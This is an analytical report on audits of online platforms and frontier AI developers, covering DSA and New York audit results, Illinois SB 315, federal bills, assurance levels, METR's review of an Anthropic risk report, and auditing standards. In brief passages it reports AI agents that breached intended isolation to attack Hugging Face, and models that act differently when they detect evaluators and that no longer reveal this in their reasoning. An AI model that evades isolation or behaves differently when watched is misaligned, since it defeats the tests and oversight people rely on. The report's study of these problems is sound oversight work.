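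FTI did not follow this advice when it audited X. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still reached negative conclusions on X's risk duties. No other auditor in the first round did so for any platform. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk and had not considered that it might also create risks.

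X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO's report was 86 pages long, compared with about 350 for FTI's. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

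Changing auditors is legal and can be done for good reasons. X has not admitted to choosing BDO for its caution, though Albert plainly thinks it did. The effect on the statistics is clearer. According to KPMG, every conclusion X received on an individual duty in 2025 was positive or positive with comments. Someone who compared only the published conclusions would think X had fixed its problems.

### How different auditors judged the same duty

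Platforms differ, so different opinions on the same duty are not necessarily inconsistent. A few cases come close to a fair comparison.

In the first round of audits, auditors handled one duty in three different ways, though the facts were much the same for every platform. The duty concerned outside bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, and nobody could fully test it because the Commission had not yet published its list of these bodies. Zalando's auditor issued a disclaimer, other auditors left the duty out of the audit, and some gave a positive conclusion because the platform had done what it could.

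In the second round of audits, X, Facebook and Instagram were all under several investigations. Because of these, X received a negative overall opinion, although no single conclusion was negative, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The same audit opinion can also mean different things for different platforms. Under the DSA, platforms must give users a way to declare that a post is commercial. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms that influencers commonly use. All eight passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour.

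Auditors varied most on systemic risk, where the law gives them the least guidance. Most checked whether the platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork was consistent. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. In these recommendations, none of the auditors named a feature that should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

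The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticizes auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law, and notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Zornetta studied all 19 first-round reports for *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) and found significant problems even in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices, which are easier to define than systemic risks.

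### Whether any audit changed a system

Some results improved in the second round of audits. The share of negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from 13–25%, depending on the duty, to zero, and the share on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%. Most platforms now offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. KPMG found that platforms had become better at disclosing the main factors in their rankings, though many still said too little about how much each factor counts.

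It is hard to know how much the audits contributed to these changes, because the law required them anyway and platforms had another year to make them. The best evidence of an audit's effect would be a recommendation, a dated change that followed it and a new test showing that the change worked. The DSA's system could produce this evidence, because platforms must respond publicly and are audited again the next year. The 2025 audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) has a separate category for partial compliance that the company has since remedied, either during the audit period or under its published plan. This is close to the evidence needed, but it covers only whether Google met a duty, not whether users were safer.

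Audit results worsened for other duties. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to appeal. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG adds that there is little evidence on whether platforms' short-term fixes will last. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of risk reports written by the platforms and found no meaningful change in how the platforms dealt with threats to elections and civic debate.

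The clearest product changes followed action by the Commission. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive personal data. Both companies made binding commitments after the Commission asked them for information. The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. It had opened the investigation that led to the fine in 2023, before any DSA audit existed, so an audit cannot have prompted it.

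There is even less evidence from New York. Some employers stopped using their tools, but none of the studies identifies a tool that became fairer because of an audit. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

### Weak audits, vague duties or weak enforcement

Critics can read this record as a failure of auditing. Auditors in New York produced reports from incomplete data, and the Comptroller questioned the independence of some of them. Auditors in Europe mostly checked paperwork. FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor could reach a firm conclusion under the same vague law and during an open investigation. X had failed to cover topics that the DSA explicitly lists, which an auditor could notice without a new theory of systemic risk. The other auditors therefore had more room to judge than they used, and they evidently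 chose to be cautious. How much their fees influenced them is a separate question about [independence](#).

The results for individual duties suggest that auditors were willing to fail their clients when the law gave them something definite to test. In 2025, auditors gave a positive conclusion 87% of the time on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, which is easy to check. On the duty to assess the risks, 32% of conclusions were positive, 45% were positive with comments, and only 5% were negative; in the other 18% of cases, the auditor did not reach a conclusion. On the duty to inform people who report illegal content, which is specific, 43% of conclusions were negative. Auditors also gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, which would be unlikely if they were simply protecting the companies that hired them.

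The figures show that auditors tend to reach softer conclusions when duties are vague, but vagueness may not be the cause. Auditors may instead be weighing the consequences, since failing a platform over a late notification does it little harm, while a negative opinion on systemic risk could damage it badly.

New York's formula for the impact ratio is precise, but the rules are vague about who must calculate it, and employers decide that for themselves. Better auditors would not solve this, because an employer that considers itself exempt never hires one. Nor would they make a client publish a bad result. Weak enforcement is the more likely explanation for the missing audits, since most test complaints never reached the agency, and the agency found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 potential violations. However, several of those 17 concerned the quality of completed audits, so the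 auditors were also at fault if those findings are right.

Weak enforcement explains less in Europe. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, and it has since fined AliExpress €550 million. But it has enforced the platforms' duties more visibly than the quality of the audits. As of December 2025, when Albert wrote, the Commission had not said whether auditors may decline to reach a conclusion during an investigation. A clear answer would take little effort and would affect some of the most important audit opinions in the next round.

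The protection of minors offers a partial test of these explanations. On the general duty to keep minors safe, the 2025 reports were positive in 52% of cases, positive with comments in 24% and negative in 10%. Auditors reached no conclusion in the other 14%. The Commission published detailed guidelines in July 2025, too late to shape most of that round. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies measured themselves against the guidelines in the 2026 reports. If vagueness was the main problem, auditors should now test this duty in more similar ways and reach firmer conclusions. The guidelines cannot explain everything, though, because FTI had already failed Pornhub on this duty the year before.

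## Audits of frontier AI developers

An auditor of a frontier AI developer mostly applies rules that the developer wrote for itself, whereas auditors of online platforms check vague duties set by legislators. The developer's rules are in its safety framework, which describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, which results it would consider worrying, and what it would do about them.

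Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 200 expert questions about biological weapons before release. If a model answers more than 60% correctly, the developer will add safeguards. The latest model gets 58%, so the developer releases it without adding safeguards.

The developer followed its framework if it tested the model it released and counted the answers correctly. It is harder to judge whether the framework is adequate. The threshold may be too high, and the framework ignores chance, although a model that scores 58% on one set of 200 questions could easily score 62% on another. Even a model that does badly on textbook questions might be unsafe, because it might be very good at working out why an experiment failed, which could help an attacker more than textbook knowledge would.

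A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model if the framework is weak. It could also break its framework without endangering anyone, for example by forgetting to test a small, harmless model.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the third US state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire outside auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

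The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A smaller company that has trained such a model must publish basic information about it but does not need an audit. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

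The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have very little conduct to examine.

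The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could reply that they do not count as "materials".

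The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and list the methods they used and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

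Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Act is unclear about whether the state can see the full version. One clause gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public records requests.

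Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, so a critical audit report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

The audit therefore shows whether the developer followed its framework, but does much less to establish whether the framework is adequate. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its risk thresholds, but the Act does not specify what the thresholds should be. In the example, a threshold of either 60% or 90% would comply. The auditor's recommendations are about how to ensure compliance.

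The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether any model is safe, though the audit may indirectly involve doing so. The section that the auditor checks for compliance also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check this thoroughly, an auditor would have to examine whether the developer's published claims about its models are true. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so many auditors will probably not examine those claims closely.

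Punishing developers for breaking their own promises also encourages them to promise less. A vague promise, such as to "apply appropriate safeguards", is almost impossible to break. A developer can also raise its threshold from 60% to 70% if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The auditor should therefore compare each release with the version of the framework in force on the day of the release, and list any promises that were too vague to test.

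### California, New York and Congress

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly audit of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that became law in 2025 does not require these audits. The committee suggests that California's audit bills kept failing because nobody had settled who could conduct audits and by what standards. The state has since tried to address this with rules for auditors.

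New York's RAISE Act does not require audits either. But California, New York and Illinois use similar definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a developer could write one framework for all three. People in California and New York could then learn from the audit published in Illinois.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would require large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a federal centre, every six months. The verifier would check compliance and judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were adequate. Its access would explicitly include staff and systems, and its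 report would have to describe any material limits on that access. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, this is a comparison of expected values. A model with anticipated benefits of $20 billion would then pass even if it had a 15% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $15 billion, yet few people would call that model safe. The verifier would also have to forecast the model's benefits, which no safety test measures and which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

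Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates checking compliance from assessing adequacy. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. Licensed verifiers would assess adequacy only at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Under the June draft, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The FRONTIER Act sensibly exempts a verifier that found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

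| Law or proposal | Outside check | Did the developer follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Yes | Only whether it covers the listed topics | Only through the ban on misleading statements |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No audit | – | – | – |
| June federal draft | Every six months | Yes | Yes | Partly, by weighing risks against benefits |
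| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, plus a separate assessment of very large developers | Yes | Very large developers only | Very large developers only, and partly |

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Scott Franklin on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

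A federal law could also displace the audits in Illinois. The June draft would restrict state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Illinois has prepared for a milder outcome by letting developers follow a federal law instead, if that law's audit requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### Four levels of assurance

Illinois does not say how confident the auditor has to be, or whether the report should give limited or reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link an auditor's confidence to the time and access the auditor had:

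| Level | Time | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between the documents and what staff do |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | A partial view of the models' internals, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across the company | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
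| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception by people who have compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

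At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, because governments might one day need to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, with very high uncertainty. Audits at the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

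Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might find that a public chatbot has excellent safeguards but never learn that employees use a version without them. Or the chatbot's website might be secure while the servers that hold the model's weights are not, so a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

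The levels help readers see what an audit could have missed. However, they measure how well an auditor can support a conclusion, not whether that conclusion is about the right thing. An AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had followed a useless framework. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from demand for deeper audits.

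### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

One review shows how the levels work in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that argued for its own estimates of how dangerous its models were. One section covered models that could automate research and development, which could speed up AI research and so bring other dangers closer. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk of this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

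METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only that section. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and details of a staff survey. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also had material from an earlier review and its own measurements of the model's abilities.

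The main evidence was a survey, because Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests to be useful. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

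Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

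The sample was also small. If the other 15 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their unanimity would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of the company's researchers disagreeing.

METR found gaps in the argument as well. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, but a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic had also assumed without argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

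METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR (2026) also criticised the miscounted survey answer in its original review, but dropped this point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

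This was roughly an AAL-1 review by the paper's criteria. It took nine weeks from the official start to publication, and METR relied on Anthropic's account of the survey and the monitoring. METR could find the miscounted answer only because Anthropic disclosed it. Otherwise, METR would probably have accepted the published result. The paper attributes this weakness to AAL-1 reviews. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

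METR's review assessed whether a model was safe in one respect and did not check whether Anthropic had followed its framework. An Illinois auditor would mainly check compliance with the framework, and might confirm that Anthropic had assessed the risk and published a summary without asking whether a survey of 16 people could support the conclusion. The auditor might raise the miscounted answer under the ban on misleading statements, but Anthropic could reply that it was an honest mistake.

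Companies can decline voluntary reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the blogger thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal use of AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the pilot gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had.

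### What the developers want

Anthropic has become much more supportive of compulsory audits. The California committee quotes a 2024 post in which the company said it expected that the law would eventually require outside testing, but that it was not yet obvious what would work. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block the release of any model that failed technical testing and auditing.

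A detailed proposal that Anthropic published at the same time would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and ask questions about risks and safeguards. It would then publish a review of whether the report had enough information, sound reasoning and appropriate redactions, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its main claims. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

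This proposal closely resembles METR's review, but it would add access to the best models and remove the veto. It would complement the Illinois audit well because it deals with how dangerous the models are. But the developer would still write the risk report, and evaluators would spend much of their time responding to its argument. A company could draw attention away from a risk by giving it little space, so evaluators should also have to list important risks that the report leaves out.

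In September Amodei offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor, as saying that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

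OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI later backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). This support is welcome but requires little sacrifice. Both companies already publish frameworks, the Illinois penalties are tiny for companies of their size, and one federal law would be easier to follow than many state laws. Trade groups have been more hostile. Several called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing a California bill.

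### Can auditors keep up?

Critics object that frontier models change too quickly for yearly audits. When METR published its review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The delay in Illinois could be much longer. If a developer violated its framework in January 2028 and the auditor finished its report on 2028 at the end of March 2029, the public might not find out until the end of April, 15 months later.

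Supporters of yearly audits usually argue that some parts of a company change slowly. The rules about who can stop a release, for example, may stay the same for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of how models behave from day to day. The June federal draft would similarly give a verifier seven days to tell the government after realising that an earlier finding no longer held, and the developer another seven to respond. Illinois has no such requirement, although developers there must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

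A shortage of experts is harder to fix by law. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. That seems too strict, since a financial auditor can examine a bank without employing a counterpart for every trader. But an auditor who cannot tell a good test of biological risk from a bad one can only check that a test took place. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could hire a specialist laboratory for the technical work. The same few laboratories might then work on most of the audits.

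The most serious objection is that an audit of documents can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and an auditor who read only the company's procedures might have been satisfied. Someone would have had to test the isolation or read the agents' messages to discover that the agents could communicate.

Tests of the models can fail too. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that newer models no longer do this, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

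Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, so auditors need deliberate tests to look for new dangers and records of ordinary use to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests. In Illinois, an auditor could request those records as "materials reasonably necessary", but the developer might well refuse because the audit assesses whether the developer followed its framework.

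## Which standards apply to the auditors

Illinois expects the auditors of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the rules for auditing a company's financial statements, and they do not cover tests of an AI model. Trade groups have objected that AI auditing barely exists as a profession. Nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for AI, though how much is missing depends on what counts as a "standard".

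Audit criteria are standards for the auditee, such as a minimum impact ratio. Engagement standards govern how the auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. Competence requirements apply to the people who do the auditing. An audit firm can show that it meets them by getting accredited, which means that an authorised body formally recognises the firm as competent and impartial.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the baseline on which states are building. Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that gave input on the state bills. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. An auditor could take criteria from it, but it has no rules on how many records to sample or who is qualified to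 sample them.

### Three audits of one vendor

Suppose the résumé vendor has promised the employer an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for women and a signed bias review for every update. Three firms audit these promises.

| What the firm did | Did the vendor meet the criteria? | Was the work sound? | Was the firm competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the ratio from every application and found 0.78 | No | Yes | Yes |
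| Checked 59 signed reviews that the vendor had picked | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Compared pairs of CVs, always with the man's first | Unknown | On paper | No |

The firm that found 0.78 did the best audit, although its client will like it least.

The firm that checked 59 reviews employs excellent statisticians, but it let the vendor choose the updates. If staff had skipped the review for 30 of the year's 300 updates, a random sample of 59 would have included at least one of those 30 about 99.9% of the time, whereas the vendor could easily have picked 59 updates that had signatures.

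The firm that compared CVs planned its work, drew its pairs at random and filed every result. However, nobody there knew that language models pick the first candidate more often, so the bias towards men it reported may not exist.

These categories overlap somewhat, since most engagement standards also forbid auditors to take on work they do not understand. But a claim that somebody audited the vendor "to recognised standards" could describe any of these audits. Asking which standards the auditor used and whom they apply to would clarify the claim.

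### What certifiers have to do

Certifiers of AI management systems have the most specific rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. That general standard sets a three-year cycle: a two-stage initial audit, a surveillance audit each year, and a fuller audit before renewal. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules on what the audit team must know about AI and how the certifier should calculate the length of an audit.

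National accreditation bodies do much to enforce these rules by inspecting certifiers' files and watching their auditors at work. Firms can also sell certificates without accreditation, and these can look much like accredited ones, so an employer that receives the vendor's certificate should check that the accreditation body lists the certifier.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the certification of management systems, so it is a poor fit for most of the other audits in this field. It does not require the certifier to score any résumés, and the resulting certificate gives the employer little information about what the auditors found. The standard does not cover a bias audit in New York or a framework audit in Illinois, though an auditor there could borrow its rules on competence.

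### What accountants have to do

ISAE 3000, the international standard that defines reasonable and limited assurance, covers almost any subject. Accountants who use it must follow a code of ethics, belong to a firm with a system for managing the quality of its work, and understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has similar attestation standards, which accountants use for SOC 2 reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. In the United States, another firm reviews the quality of such work every three years, and an accountant who does it badly can lose their licence.

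The most useful part of ISAE 3000 for AI may be its test for criteria. An accountant may accept an engagement only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors in similar circumstances would measure the subject reasonably consistently. Auditors can agree on whether a frontier model answered more than 60% of 200 questions correctly, but a promise to add "appropriate safeguards" fails the test because they may well disagree on whether the developer kept it. A threshold that the developer chose because it knew its model would pass would probably not be neutral.

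Accountants normally presume that criteria set by law are suitable. Illinois law, however, directs the auditor to a framework that the company wrote. An accountant who applied ISAE 3000 strictly might have to report that parts of the framework are too vague to audit, which would be useful for the public to know.

ISAE 3000 has no rules specific to AI, such as how many queries to run, what access to insist on or how to check that the audited model is the one in use. It lets accountants rely on an outside expert, provided they assess the expert's competence and objectivity and decide whether the work is adequate. That last step would be hard for an accountant who knows nothing about language models.

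People who are not accountants can also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. A research group such as METR could do so, but it would first have to set up much of the same administration as an accounting firm.

### Internal auditors and newer schemes

The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards took effect in January 2025. They require the head of internal audit to answer to the board, and an outside assessor to examine the quality of the department's work at least every five years. A company could apply them to the staff who check whether its AI controls work. They do not cover reporting to the public, and they are as general about AI as the accountants' standards.

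Several organisations are trying to fill gaps in the general standards. The AICPA and AIUC, a company that arranges insurance for AI agents, have announced a joint offering. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it combines a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents, and includes quarterly technical tests by auditors. AIUC-1 supplies AI-specific criteria, and the AICPA supplies an established way to examine controls and report on them.

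This combination is sensible, and quarterly tests are a clear improvement on yearly ones, although a vendor that releases 300 updates a year would still release about 75 between tests. Insurers have a good reason to want a strict standard because they pay when an insured agent causes harm, but only if the harm leads to a claim. A rejected applicant who never learns that software was involved costs an insurer nothing, so a standard based on claims could omit the problem that bias audits are meant to find.

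Professional bodies focus on individual auditors. Since 2025, ISACA, an association of technology auditors, has offered a credential in AI auditing to people who already hold certain audit qualifications. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria and trains people to apply them. Such credentials are evidence of what someone has studied, but in most places an auditor can work without one.

### California's registry of AI auditors

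California enacted two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors directly. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An earlier version of the bill would have started two years sooner.

A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier definition, found in the drafting history of SB 813, the companion law, instead covered audits of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. Under the enacted wording, someone who checks the résumé vendor's signed reviews for compliance with California law would need to register, but someone who only runs altered résumés through the model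 might not, even though that test could reveal more about how the model treats women.

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, the California laws it audits against, and any relevant certifications or accreditations. It must also file a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards the auditor uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may redact trade secrets from this document. The law does not require applicants to pass an examination or the agency to check their competence. The registry must carry a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

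The main engagement rule requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none is available, the rule requires nothing. The auditor first decides whether an appropriate standard is available, and the agency may never review that decision unless somebody complains. An auditor could also cite NIST's framework, which is widely recognized, and still have no rule about sampling. The agency can adopt regulations and would do well to name in them the engagement standards it considers appropriate.

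AB 1405 is much more specific about reports. Each one must set out the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documentation, and whether the auditee followed its own safety protocols within that scope. Where appropriate, the auditor must also describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The report must disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access, which could include being unable to query the résumé model. The report goes to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

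The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documentation for at least ten years. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a company may be able to delete an AI system's logs after six months. A careful auditor would therefore keep enough data to repeat the calculation, such as each person's score and group, without names.

If an auditor breaks the law, the agency can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to put things right, remove it from the registry. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but the law doesn't require it to inspect auditors' work routinely. New York's experience with complaints suggests that this could leave many bad audits undiscovered.

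### Special treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements for independence and competence if they comply with their profession's rules. These include California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. If their reports also address the same subject matter, the law treats them as meeting its requirements for reports too.

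This avoids making accountants follow two similar rulebooks, but it also covers any further professional standards the agency may adopt for AI auditors. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules would count as meeting those too. For example, if the agency required anyone leading an audit of a language model to have tested one before, an accountant who never had could argue that following the profession's rules was enough. The AICPA's code requires professional competence, which limits the work an accountant can take on, but the accounting profession would interpret that requirement.

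The agency also cannot discipline accountants in the usual way. If it finds that one has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has long experience disciplining accountants, but it would need outside help to judge whether an AI model had been tested well.

### The voluntary verifiers

California's other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of AI auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state designates IVOs as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that consider factors such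 as false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

The bill changed a great deal in its last months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier version in July, and its account is a poor guide to the law that passed:

| | Version before the committee in July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new commission of seven | An existing state agency |
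| Standards for AI systems | The commission writes a minimum standard and an advanced one | The agency considers existing standards but need not write any |
| What an IVO is expert in | Judging whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum | Assessing risks and choosing how to measure them |
| How often the state reviews its rules | At least once a year | "Regularly" |

The enacted law has the state write criteria for auditors, who then propose how they will judge AI systems. This is a much smaller job than writing criteria for the systems themselves, as the July version would have required, and a state agency can probably finish it on time. However, two IVOs could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions while both follow the law. Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, so outsiders should at least be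 able to compare them.

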